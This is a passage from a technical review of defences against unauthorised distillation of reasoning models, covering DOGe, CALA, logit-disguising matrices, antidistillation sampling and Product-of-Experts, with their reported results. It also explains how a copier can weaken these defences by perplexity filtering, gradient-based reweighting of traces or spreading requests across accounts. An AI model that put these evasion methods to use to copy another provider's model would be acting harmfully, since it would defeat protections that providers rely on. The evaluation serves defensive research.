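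The meaning of these losses depends on the comparison student, which the paper describes in two ways. It is a student that learned from the undefended teacher in the description of the metrics, but the original student before any distillation in the caption to the main results. If the caption is right, the results lack a score for students trained on clean text, so readers cannot calculate R from them.

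A different group, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), tested DOGe in *Answer-then-Edit* against students that had clearly learned from clean traces. The DeepSeek teacher again kept its accuracy, going from 90.7% to 91.8% on GSM8K, 73.2% to 73.5% on MATH, and 50.8% to 50.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. However, the students lost very little accuracy. The table compares the two groups' results for the same teacher and students.

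| Student and test | Change reported in *DOGe* | Change reported in *Answer-then-Edit* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | −12.9 points | −2.7 points (35.1% to 32.3%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | −20.8 points | −1.3 points (8.3% to 7.0%) |
| Gemma-3-1b-it, GSM8K | −22.7 points | −2.4 points (46.2% to 43.8%) |
| Gemma-3-1b-it, MATH | −20.4 points | +0.3 points (17.8% to 18.1%) |

The largest loss *Answer-then-Edit* reports for DOGe was 5.8 points, for a larger Llama student on MMLU-Pro. The results are averages over five runs, but the paper promotes a rival defence that rewrites finished traces, so its authors had no incentive to find DOGe's best setting. The set-ups also differed, since the small Llama student scored only 8.3% on MATH after training on clean traces and so couldn't have lost 20.8 points. Even so, a provider shouldn't count on the larger losses until it has reproduced them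 with its own teacher and a student trained on clean traces.

It is just as unclear which data the defence should be trained on. In one part of their paper, Li and colleagues say that training it on Tulu harms students more than training it on GSM8K does. In an appendix, they say that training on Tulu harms students slightly less and improves the teacher more.

The example traces in *DOGe* show some of what the training changes. In a successful case, the reasoning stays coherent but contains many more expressions of doubt and repeated checks. In a failed one, it mixes languages and drifts into meaningless words before reaching the correct answer. A language model judged between 19% and 31% of the defended reasoning unnatural in samples from the four tests. That doesn't fit well with the claim that genuine users can't perceive the changes, although it is hard to say how much of the unnaturalness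 the defence caused without a rate for the undefended teacher.

### What is fixed once the weights change

The new head produces the logits for every request, so every user gets the defended model, whatever sampling method the service uses. A customer who asks a science question receives the altered reasoning, along with any loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage for developers who release their weights, because nobody can switch the defence off by changing the sampling settings. But someone who has the weights already has the model, so they don't need to distil it, and they could also retrain the head themselves.

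In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) object that a model defended in this way is "either defensive or not at all", and that the strength of the defence can't change without retraining. This is partly right, but a provider can keep both heads and swap them, as Li and colleagues point out, since the rest of the model is identical. A provider could in principle also use a weighted average of the two heads' matrices. Both heads multiply the same hidden state, so a mixture of 30% new head and 70% old head would give logits 30% of the way from the old values to the new ones. The strength control on Dao and colleagues' trained add-on works this way. Li and colleagues varied the strength only by retraining with a different λ, so it is unknown how well a mixed head would protect against distillation.

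A provider could keep both heads, using the ordinary one for trusted customers and the defended one for suspicious accounts. Whether this helps depends on how many of the copier's requests the provider detects. *Antidistillation is Cheap* simulated imperfect detection by applying a different defence, which steers the style of responses, to only part of the student's training set. The student scored about as well as one trained on undefended text when a quarter or half of the responses were defended, and the damage became pronounced only at three quarters and above. If DOGe behaves similarly, a copier who spreads requests over many accounts and gets half of them past the detector would lose almost nothing.

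The provider has to rebuild the defence for each new release, because the head works with the hidden states of one particular model, and further training of the earlier layers changes what those states represent. Rebuilding it means generating new responses, training a new head and searching for λ again. The head takes only 100 steps to train, but the provider must also train at least one student on the resulting text to judge each candidate value of λ. The proxies may also need replacing, because the method is simplest when they share the teacher's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. If a release has a new tokenizer, the provider may have no suitable proxies until it trains or adapts some.

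## Training a small add-on for an unchanged teacher

The add-on that Dao and colleagues trained, Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters or CALA, leaves all the teacher's weights frozen, including the LM head that DOGe retrains. At each position $t$, the head turns the hidden state $h_t$ into the original logits $\tilde{z}_t$. A small network, the adapter, turns the same hidden state into a correction for every token in the vocabulary:

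$$z_t = \tilde{z}_t + A_\theta(h_t)$$

Training changes only the adapter's parameters, $\theta$. If the adapter were a single matrix, adding its output would be mathematically the same as changing the head, as Li and colleagues do in DOGe. The important differences between CALA and DOGe are how each learns the correction and how easily the provider can reduce its strength.

The adapter learns from 6,800 questions in MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics problems, and the teacher's responses to them. Training combines an anti-distillation loss, which makes the traces worse training data, with a utility loss, which keeps the output close to the original teacher's.

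### The proxy student's temporary step

The anti-distillation loss relies on a proxy student, which reads the teacher's traces and predicts each next token. Its imitation loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, is low when it gives high probability to the tokens the teacher wrote. Ordinary distillation would adjust the proxy's weights $\phi$ to lower that loss. CALA instead moves them a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises it fastest:

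$$\phi^+ = \phi + \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{\lVert \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} \rVert}$$

Dividing by the gradient's length gives every step the same size, 0.001 in the experiments. CALA uses the altered proxy to compute one update of the adapter, then discards the altered proxy and returns to $\phi$.

The altered proxy is a slightly worse imitator of the teacher than before. CALA trains the adapter to move the teacher's probabilities towards this proxy's predictions:

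$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anti}} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(s_t^+ \,\|\, p_t\big)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $s_t^+$ is the altered proxy's distribution over the next token and $p_t$ is the adapted teacher's. CALA compares them only on the altered proxy's 50 most probable tokens, after rescaling each distribution so that the probabilities of those tokens add up to 100%. This focuses the training on plausible tokens.

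The weight $w_t$ is the entropy of the altered proxy's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. (Dao and colleagues divide the entropy by its maximum possible value, but that constant cancels out in this formula.) A position where the proxy is split 60/40 between two tokens counts 12 times as much as one where it is split 99/1.

In the baker's problem, the proxy is probably almost certain of "84" after "7 × 12 =", so that position has little influence and the arithmetic stays correct. After "7 × 12 = 84.", the original teacher gives "Subtract" a probability of 60% and "Roughly" 40%. If the altered proxy gives them 35% and 65%, the adapter can match these probabilities by adding about 1 to the logit of "Roughly".

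DOGe pushes the teacher away from its proxies' predictions, while CALA pulls it towards those of a slightly damaged proxy. Because the damaging step is so small, this proxy may still predict much the same tokens as the undamaged one. If so, CALA's traces would teach a student poorly mainly because they resemble what a weak student would already write.

Dao and colleagues also tested CALA without the temporary step. At the strongest setting, where the teacher scored about 65 to 66% on GSM8K, the student scored 41.0% without the step and 34.2% with it. At the next milder setting, the student scored 46.2% and the teacher 77.7% without the step, compared with 47.3% and 79.2% with it. These are single runs, and student accuracy varies most between runs at the strongest setting, so it is uncertain how much the step contributes.

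### Staying close to the original teacher

The utility loss is the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{util}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde{p}_t \,\|\, p_t\big) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \mathrm{JS}\big(p_t,\, \tilde{p}_t^{\,(m)}\big)$$

The KL term compares the adapted distribution with the original teacher's, $\tilde{p}_t$, on the original's 50 most probable tokens. It grows quickly when the adapter lowers the probability of a token that was likely under the original.

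The other term uses an early next-token prediction, $\tilde{p}_t^{\,(m)}$, which CALA gets by passing the hidden state of an intermediate layer through the LM head. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a version of KL that gives the same value whichever distribution comes first. Dao and colleagues reason that a middle layer's prediction already gives fluent continuations higher probability but does not yet determine specific facts, so staying compatible with it should keep the text natural.

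Their tests suggest that the KL term is mainly responsible for preserving the teacher's accuracy. At one setting, the teacher scored 83.5% on GSM8K with the full method and 70.1% without that term. Removing the middle-layer term had much less effect on accuracy. In one run without it, the teacher scored 88.4% and the student 54.1%, about as good a trade-off as the full method's 89.7% and 55.5%.

Rescaling leaves a gap in this protection. Each loss covers only its own list of 50 tokens, so none directly penalises probability that moves to a token outside all the lists. Dao and colleagues limit the problem by sampling only from the adapted teacher's 50 most probable tokens, but such a token can still enter that group.

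### The rule for conflicting gradients

At each training step, the utility loss has a gradient $g_u$ and the anti-distillation loss has a gradient $g_a$. Sometimes both losses would improve from the same change to the adapter, and sometimes a change that helps one undoes the other. A fixed weight between them suits only some of these cases, so CALA recalculates the weight $\lambda$ at every step:

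$$d = g_u + \lambda\,g_a, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \kappa - \frac{g_u \cdot g_a}{\lVert g_a \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}\right)$$

The combined gradient is $d$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The fraction measures how much of $g_a$ the utility gradient already contains. $\kappa$ is the minimum amount of $g_a$ that the combined gradient must contain, and is 0.5 in the experiments. The table shows three invented cases with two parameters, where $g_a$ is (1, 0).

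| How the gradients relate | $g_u$ | $\lambda$ | Combined gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly aligned | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Unrelated | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) |
| Opposed | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.1 | (0.5, 0.8) |

The first number of the combined gradient never falls below 0.5. Dao and colleagues prove that, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, the rule makes the smallest change to $g_u$ that ensures this. In plain gradient descent, a small enough step would therefore always lower the anti-distillation loss. Their experiments use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each parameter's update separately, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them.

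The rule has no matching minimum for the utility loss. The more the utility gradient opposes the defence, the more weight the defence receives. Even so, the teacher did better with the rule than without it. At one setting, the teacher scored 83.5% with the full method but 66.6% without the rule, and the student scored 42.0% without the rule. The full method brought the teacher that low only at its strongest setting, where the student scored 34.2%. A carefully tuned fixed weight might close some of this gap.

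### Changing the strength without retraining

Once training is over, the provider can scale the correction by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_t^{(\delta)} = \tilde{z}_t + \delta\,A_\theta(h_t)$$

At $\delta = 0$ the output is the original teacher's, and at $\delta = 1$ the full correction applies. If the adapter adds 1 to the logit of "Roughly", the chance of "Subtract" is 60% at $\delta = 0$, 48% at $\delta = 0.5$ and 35% at $\delta = 1$. The provider can change $\delta$ between requests.

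Accuracy falls very unevenly as $\delta$ increases. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, raising $\delta$ from 0.25 to 0.80 lowered the teacher's GSM8K accuracy from 89.7% to 79.2% and the student's from 55.5% to 47.3%. Raising $\delta$ further to 0.85 lowered them to 65.1% and 34.2%. A provider would have to find the usable range by testing, and the main experiments use no value above 0.85.

### How well it protects

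The main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-1.5B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. Dao and colleagues generated traces for GSM8K, MATH and MMLU with the adapter in place, trained the student on these traces and compared the results with those for the decoding-time defence from *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025).

CALA did best on GSM8K. With the teacher at 79 to 80%, the student scored 47.7% under CALA and 50.8% under antidistillation sampling. On MATH, both defences had little to remove. With the teacher just under 58%, the student scored 12.7% under CALA and 13.1% under antidistillation sampling, compared with 14.1% after training on ordinary traces. Dao and colleagues describe CALA as "particularly effective" on MATH when the teacher stays accurate, but differences this small, from single runs, don't support that.

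The MMLU results, also from single runs, are more mixed:

| Setting | CALA: teacher / student | Antidistillation sampling: teacher / student |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 72.2% / 50.9% | 69.5% / 50.4% |
| Second | 68.4% / 49.9% | 68.0% / 49.4% |
| Third | 67.7% / 48.0% | 65.4% / 47.9% |
| Strongest | 63.5% / 47.0% | 62.3% / 43.6% |

At the strongest setting, CALA protects less well than antidistillation sampling. The student scores 3.4 points higher under CALA, although the teachers' scores are only 1.2 points apart. Measured from the student's starting score of 25.6%, CALA removes 16% of the gain from distillation and antidistillation sampling removes 30%. Dao and colleagues point out that antidistillation sampling badly damages the text at that setting. CALA's adapter learned only from mathematics problems, which may limit its effect on general knowledge.

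Differences in sampling temperature weaken all three tests. Three of CALA's four settings use a temperature of 0.5 and the other uses 0.75, while the undefended teacher and antidistillation sampling use 0.9 or higher. A lower temperature can make the teacher more accurate and its traces less varied, with or without an adapter. At CALA's weakest setting, the teacher scored 2.4 points higher on MATH and 2.2 points higher on MMLU than the undefended teacher did at 0.9, which suggests that temperature contributed to the results. Testing the undefended teacher at 0.5 would have shown how large that contribution was.

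The choice of proxy may explain why CALA protected better than antidistillation sampling against the Gemma student but worse against the Qwen one. The Qwen student was Qwen2.5-3B, the same model that antidistillation sampling used as its proxy, so the defender had guessed the copier's model exactly. CALA used the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. The Qwen result may therefore reflect that correct guess more than a difference between the two methods.

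Dao and colleagues also tested whether the protection carries over to questions unlike the training data. They trained the student on MMLU traces and tested it on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. When both teachers scored 37.9%, the student scored 27.2% under CALA and 31.2% under antidistillation sampling. When both scored 36.9%, the student scored 23.3% and 23.1%, respectively. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%. Scores this close to guessing are weak evidence about either defence.

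The CALA paper reports an attempt to reproduce DOGe that adds to the doubts about that method. It used the official code and tuned the main settings, but in some runs the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K collapsed to about 31%. The usable runs left the teacher at 83 to 87% and the student at 55 to 57%. With CALA, the student averaged 52.2% when the teacher was at 83%. The paper is promoting a rival method, but its results agree with the small losses that *Answer-then-Edit* reported for DOGe.

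### Discarding the most surprising traces

Dao and colleagues then tested CALA against an attacker who cleans the data before training. The attacker uses the student's original base model to calculate the perplexity of every trace, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. The attacker then discards the 20% of traces with the highest perplexity and trains on the rest. This filtering needs no extra calls to the teacher and little computation compared with training. The GSM8K results come from single runs.

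| Teacher accuracy, CALA / antidistillation sampling | CALA: student before → after filtering | Antidistillation sampling: student before → after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 89.7% / 89.7% | 55.5% → 56.4% | 61.0% → 59.6% |
| 83.5% / 84.0% | 50.8% → 54.0% | 55.7% → 56.7% |
| 79.2% / 78.9% | 47.3% → 51.8% | 50.4% → 50.0% |
| 65.1% / 64.8% | 34.2% → 44.6% | 38.6% → 41.3% |

At CALA's strongest setting, filtering raises the student's score by 10.4 points, to just above the 43.5% it scored before distillation. At the setting where the teacher scores about 79%, CALA removes 77% of the gain from distillation before filtering and 49% afterwards. These percentages are based on a score of 59.7% for the student distilled without the defence in the same set of runs. The student improves even though filtering removes a fifth of its data, so much of the harm must have come from a minority of unusual traces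 that are easy to find.

CALA keeps its lead over antidistillation sampling at the two milder settings but not at the two stronger ones. The filter may suit CALA better, because a nonsense token repeated hundreds of times quickly becomes predictable, so a trace full of such repeats can have low perplexity and pass. Libon and colleagues' script would remove the repeats. Dao and colleagues did not test paraphrasing or an attacker who uses a verifier to select traces, and they warn against reading their results as protection against adaptive attacks in general.

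### The proxy has to share the teacher's tokens

CALA compares the proxy and the teacher token by token, so both must divide text in the same way. The teacher derives from a Qwen model, so Dao and colleagues could use a Qwen proxy and only had to resize its vocabulary table to match. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter proxy with a 3-billion-parameter one from the same family gave a similar trade-off on GSM8K. They state that this shows robustness to the proxy's size, but not to its family or tokenizer. Using a proxy with a different tokenizer would require translating probabilities between vocabularies, or a loss that compares whole sequences.

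As with DOGe, the restriction doesn't apply to the copier's student. For a provider with its own tokenizer, the practical proxy is probably a small model from its own range.

An add-on can also work without a proxy. *Antidistillation is Cheap* describes one for a Gemma teacher with 12 billion parameters. The provider asks the teacher to answer 200 problems normally and again in a disruptive style, for example one that starts down a wrong path and then backtracks. The average difference between the teacher's internal activations in the two cases gives a steering vector. Adding this vector during generation produces the style without any instruction. With four styles mixed at random, three of the four student models lost roughly 9 to 11% on GSM8K, while the teacher's accuracy changed little. However, the paper's tests also showed that a capable language model could rewrite the resulting traces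 into good training data.

### A matrix that disguises the information in the logits

The learned matrix in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* is also an add-on for a frozen teacher. Its design starts from conditional mutual information, a measure of how much the teacher's probabilities reveal beyond the correct answer.

The measure is easier to understand for image classifiers. Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, group a classifier's outputs by the correct label and calculate how far each output lies from its group's average:

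$$I(X;\hat{Y}\,|\,Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_X \,\|\, \bar{q}_Y)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the image, $Y$ its correct label, $\hat{Y}$ the label the classifier predicts, $q_X$ its output probabilities and $\bar{q}_Y$ the average output for that label. Suppose the classifier gives one dog picture 90% dog, 9% cat and 1% truck, and another 90% dog, 1% cat and 9% truck. The average is 90%, 5% and 5%, and each output has a divergence of 0.037 from it. A student can learn from this difference that the first dog looks more like a cat. If the classifier gave both pictures the average output, the divergence would be zero, and the student would learn little more than the label. Ye and colleagues retrain the whole classifier to lower this divergence. They report that after retraining, no distillation method they tried produced a better student than one trained without the teacher, while classifiers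 protected by earlier training defences could all still be distilled.

For a language model, the input $X$ is the text so far, the label $Y$ is the correct next token and the output $Z$ is the list of logits. The aim is to reduce $I(X;Z\,|\,Y)$, the information the logits give about the text once the correct token is known. For example, "84" can follow both "7 × 12 =" and "90 − 6 =", but the other tokens with high logits will differ, and a student that sees the logits can learn from those differences.

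The defence multiplies the logits by a matrix before the softmax:

$$Z' = (E + AB)\,Z$$

$E$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and $AB$ is the learned correction. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a full matrix would have 22.5 billion entries. $A$ has 32 columns and $B$ has 32 rows, so together they have 9.6 million entries.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \cos(g, g')$$

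where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is now the teacher's own loss on the correct next token, and lowering it protects the teacher's accuracy. To compute the other term, the defender works out how a proxy student would update its weights if it distilled from the original logits ($g$) and from the altered ones ($g'$). The cosine is 1 when the two updates point the same way. During training it fell from about 1 to −0.2, so the altered logits moved the proxy in a direction slightly opposed to the useful one.

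The information theory supports this method less than it seems to. A theorem in the paper shows that multiplying the logits by a matrix can never increase the conditional mutual information. But the amount of information stays the same if the original logits can be recovered from the altered ones, and they almost always can be when the matrix is an identity matrix plus a small correction of this kind. The protection therefore has to come from making the information harder for ordinary distillation to use. Nobody has proved that turning the gradients reduces the information in the logits, which the paper lists as a limitation.

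The table shows student accuracy under standard logit distillation. The students trained on worked solutions alone or on worked solutions together with the teacher's logits for the same text.

| Student and test | Text only | Text and original logits | Text and altered logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 68.4% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 58.8% | 62.9% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 46.9% | 46.3% | 42.9% |
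| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 59.9% | 60.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 49.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |

The altered logits lowered accuracy in every row, but a copier who tests its student would train on text alone whenever that works better. On MATH, this reduces the copier's loss from 6.8 points to 1.4. On GSM8K, the larger Qwen student still gains from the altered logits, but 31% less than it would from the original ones. The defence also works best against the proxies, the student models used to train it. Across the distillation methods tested on GSM8K, the proxies lost 8.8 points on average, compared with 4.5 for the other students.

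### Does the matrix help when only text goes out?

The experiments don't test students trained on text from the defended teacher. The students' text came from the datasets' own solutions or, for MMLU, from models without the matrix. In the ideal case that the paper describes, the logits reveal only the correct token, and logit distillation becomes ordinary training on text. A copier who sees only text already trains this way, so pushing the logits towards that ideal takes nothing more away from them.

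*ADS-C* (2026), which adapts antidistillation sampling to classifiers, confirmed the same limit experimentally for a defence that never changes the top answer. The matrix, however, can change which token ranks first. In one example, the original teacher multiplies 3 trees by 7 birds, while the defended one lists the trees and adds up the birds. Such changes might make the text slightly worse or slightly better for a student, but the matrix is not trained for either effect. The method therefore makes sense mainly for a provider that wants to keep returning probabilities. A provider that doesn't need to return them can stop, which leaves the copier with only text and does not reduce the teacher's accuracy.

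## Changing the choice of tokens during generation

*Antidistillation Sampling*, by Savani, Trockman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced a decoding-time defence of the same name. For each token the teacher could write next, the method estimates the harm to a student from training on that token, then makes the more harmful tokens more likely. Dao and colleagues compared CALA with this defence.

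### From one training step to a score for every token

The provider chooses a proxy student and a task to protect, such as school mathematics. It holds out some questions and has the undefended teacher generate traces answering them. The proxy's loss on the task, $\ell(\theta)$, is low when the proxy, with weights $\theta$, gives these traces high probability.

Suppose the proxy takes one training step on a single token $v$, which the teacher wrote after the text $x$. Gradient descent moves its weights to

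$$\theta^+ = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p(v\,|\,x;\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The step makes $v$ more probable, and it also changes how well the proxy does on the protected task. That side effect is the loss after the step minus the loss before it:

$$\Delta(v) = \ell(\theta^+) - \ell(\theta)$$

If $\Delta(v)$ is positive, learning to write $v$ made the proxy worse at the task, so the defence is designed to make the teacher write $v$ more often.

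Calculating $\Delta$ this way would take too much computation. At every position, the provider would have to take a separate training step for each token in the vocabulary, perhaps 150,000 of them, and measure the loss on all the held-out traces after each step.

For a small step, the change in the loss is close to the step size times a directional derivative:

$$\frac{\Delta(v)}{\eta} \approx \nabla\ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log p(v\,|\,x;\theta)$$

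The first gradient, $g$, is the direction in weight space that raises the task loss fastest. The second is the direction in which training on $v$ moves the weights. Their product is positive when the two directions point broadly the same way. The provider calculates $g$ once and stores it, since it doesn't depend on the token or the text, but the second gradient differs for every candidate token.

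A dot product has the same value in either order, which removes this last obstacle. The product above is also the rate at which $\log p(v)$ changes when the weights move along $g$. So the provider makes two copies of the proxy, one moved slightly along $g$ and therefore a little worse at the task, the other moved the opposite way and a little better. Comparing their predictions gives a finite-difference estimate:

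$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p(v\,|\,x;\theta+\varepsilon g) - \log p(v\,|\,x;\theta-\varepsilon g)}{2\varepsilon}$$

Running each copy once scores every token in the vocabulary. If the worse copy assigns a token a higher probability than the better copy does, that token pulls a student towards the worse copy.

The defence then adds these scores to the teacher's own log-probabilities and samples the next token with probability

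$$\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_T(v\,|\,x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(v)\right)$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability, $\tau$ the temperature, and $Z$ the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The strength of the defence is $\lambda$, and at $\lambda = 0$ the rule is ordinary temperature sampling.

If $\varepsilon$ is too small, rounding errors obscure the difference between the copies, and if it is too large, the estimate no longer approximates the derivative. Savani and colleagues chose 0.01 but advise checking the value on the actual model. The scale of $\lambda$ varies between implementations. In the original paper's example traces, a $\lambda$ of 0.0036 leaves the teacher at 71% on GSM8K, while Libon and colleagues, with the same teacher and proxy, needed about 0.107 to reach 70%. A provider should therefore choose $\lambda$ by measuring the teacher's accuracy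 instead of relying on published values.

### One choice among three words

In the baker's problem, the teacher has written "7 × 12 = 84." We consider three continuations, one of which is nonsense. The numbers are invented, and we set $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\tau = 1$.

| Next word | Teacher | Better proxy | Worse proxy | $\hat\Delta$ | Sampled at λ = 0.3 | Sampled at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
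| Subtract | 59% | 80.0% | 78.9% | −0.7 | 32.4% | 8.5% |
| Roughly | 40% | 19.5% | 20.5% | 2.5 | 57.2% | 39.4% |
| Tuesday | 1% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 9.1 | 10.4% | 52.1% |

For the token "Roughly", the calculation is (log 0.205 − log 0.195) / 0.02 = 2.5. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the defence multiplies the token's weight by $e^{0.3 \times 2.5} = e^{0.75}$, or about 2.1, then divides by the new total of all the weights.

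"Tuesday" gets the highest score even though its probability differs by only a tenth of a point between the two proxies, because the score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and a small difference can produce a large ratio when both are small. At the milder setting, the teacher usually generates a harmless detour. Doubling $\lambda$ squares every multiplier, which makes the nonsense word "Tuesday" the most likely choice. The only term in the formula that makes "Tuesday" less likely is the teacher's own low probability for it.

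### Why altered tokens put the answer at risk

Each sampled token becomes part of the text from which the teacher predicts the next one. After writing "Roughly", the teacher must continue from an estimate and correct it later, and after writing "Tuesday", it must return to the subject of the rolls. The score measures only a token's effect on a student, not its effect on the rest of the solution.

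Small risks also add up over a long trace. If each altered choice has a 0.1% chance of derailing the solution for good, a trace with 500 altered choices has a 39% chance of being derailed.

The teacher often recovers. In one example trace at the 71% setting, it began with stray words, wrote that it wasn't designed for sales calculations, then started again and solved the problem correctly. But in an example from Allouah and colleagues, the teacher repeated the question among stray words and never began the solution.

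The teacher's accuracy in use could be lower than the reported figures. In the tests, when the reasoning finished or hit the length limit, Savani and colleagues appended a heading for the final answer and let the model generate 32 more tokens. A teacher that had reached the limit by writing nonsense could therefore still give an answer. Customers would get the same help only if the provider built this step into the service.

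### The original results against temperature sampling

The main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. The provider used 30% of the training questions to calculate $g$, and the copier collected traces for the other 70%. The baseline was ordinary sampling at increasing temperatures.

On MMLU, the undefended teacher scored 72% and the student up to 52%. Raising the temperature until the teacher lost 4% left the student at about 52%. Antidistillation sampling with the same loss for the teacher reduced the student's score to as little as 40%. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the student from 65% to 56% when the teacher fell from 90% to 89%, while ordinary sampling with the same loss for the teacher didn't lower the student's score. When antidistillation sampling reduced the teacher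 to 70%, the student did worse than before distillation. Temperature sampling had that effect only once the teacher had fallen to 20%.

The conference slides for *Antidistillation Sampling* also compare the benchmarks when the teacher loses 5%. The student loses about 10%, 20% and 3%. The slides label the last benchmark, presumably MATH, a "hard task".

These results are for a copier who trains on all the outputs as received. Dao and colleagues used the same three models and found little or no protection at mild settings, where the original results had shown gains. The original curves are smoothed fits through individual runs, so small differences near the undefended teacher's accuracy may not be reliable.

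Other tests support the idea behind the scores. Savani and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens and flipped their signs at random, which disturbs the teacher by a similar amount but removes the information about which tokens do harm. The real scores gave a better trade-off than the shuffled ones. During distillation, the student's loss fell on the defended traces but rose on the held-out traces, so learning from the defended traces made it worse at ordinary reasoning. The method also worked when teacher, proxy and student were all Qwen models or all Llama models.

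The derivation covers only one step, on one token, by a proxy at its starting weights, while a real copier takes thousands of steps on whole traces with a different model. It also assumes that the copier gives every trace the same weight.

### The distillation game

Allouah and colleagues drop the assumption of equal weights. They describe distillation as a game in which the teacher moves first. The original teacher has a distribution $\pi_0$ over complete outputs, and the provider releases a defended version, $\pi$. The student then chooses how much weight to give each output, so that it effectively trains on a third distribution, $\pi'$. If $v(x,y)$ is the value to the student of output $y$ for prompt $x$, the game is

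$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim\pi'}\big[v(x,y)\big]$$

The provider tries to lower this number, while the student tries to raise it. A limit on the average KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ keeps the teacher useful. A second limit, between $\pi'$ and $\pi$, restricts how selective the student can be. The student can ignore or emphasise an output, but can't train on one that the teacher never released.

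For a given $v$, each side has a simple best response to a fixed opponent:

$$\pi'(y|x) \propto \pi(y|x)\,e^{\beta v(x,y)}, \qquad \pi(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

The student gives exponentially more weight to valuable traces, while the provider makes them exponentially rarer. The numbers $\beta$ and $\lambda$ depend on the two limits.

In practice, the student estimates the value of each trace with the same dot product that antidistillation sampling uses, but with the sign reversed. A trace is valuable if training on it would lower the student's loss on a validation set. For example, if two traces had values of 2 and −1, their weights at $\beta = 0.5$, the setting used in the experiments, would be in the ratio $e^{1}$ to $e^{-0.5}$, and the more valuable trace would get 82% of the total weight.

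To use this attack, the copier needs a validation set with good reasoning for the task, which is easy to find for school mathematics and harder to find for specialised work. The copier must also calculate gradients for individual traces, but does not need to make extra calls to the teacher or know which defence produced the text.

### What happens to antidistillation sampling when the student adapts

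The experiments used the same teacher, proxy and student as the original paper. The table gives averages over three runs and includes Product-of-Experts, the less compute-intensive defence that Allouah and colleagues propose.

| Test and defence | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% |
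| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% |
| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% |

Reweighting the traces doesn't help a student of the undefended teacher, because nearly all of that teacher's traces are worth learning from. Defended traces are a mixture of good and bad, so a student can gain by giving the good ones more weight. Against the adaptive student on GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the student's score by 5.2 points and the score of the model the provider's customers use by 5.1 points.

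The share of the gain that the defence removes depends on the student's starting score. Allouah and colleagues report only 0.8% on GSM8K for the Llama model before training, but Savani and colleagues note that such base models score very low unless the prompt includes worked examples in the expected format. Dao and colleagues give a fairer starting score of 43.5%. Using that score, antidistillation sampling removes all of the gain from a student that weights traces equally and roughly 40% from one that adapts. The share for the adaptive student falls to only 9% if the starting score is 0.8%.

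Crude filtering doesn't explain the recovery. In a separate set of runs, the copier discarded traces that contained an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row. This raised the equal-weights student's score by 2.6 points for antidistillation sampling, but the adaptive student, which trained on the unfiltered traces, still scored 15.7 points higher. Allouah and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could recover, because their attacker doesn't choose prompts, query the model again or rewrite traces. It also doesn't continue training with reinforcement learning, which Javaheri and colleagues tested against antidistillation sampling.

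The experiments don't include, for comparison, an ordinary teacher whose temperature has been raised until it also scores about 82%, so they can't show how much of the remaining protection comes from the choice of tokens and how much from the teacher's lower accuracy.

### The Product-of-Experts rule

Putting the gradient-based value into the provider's best response gives, in principle, antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues substitute a value that is easier to calculate, the gap between how probable the output is under the teacher and under the proxy:

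$$v(x,y) = \log \pi_0(y|x) - \log \pi_P(y|x)$$

The reasoning is that an output the teacher finds likely and the proxy finds unlikely probably contains something the student hasn't learned. With this value, the provider's best response becomes

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{-\gamma(\log\pi_0(y|x)-\log\pi_P(y|x))} = \pi_0(y|x)^{1-\gamma}\,\pi_P(y|x)^{\gamma}$$

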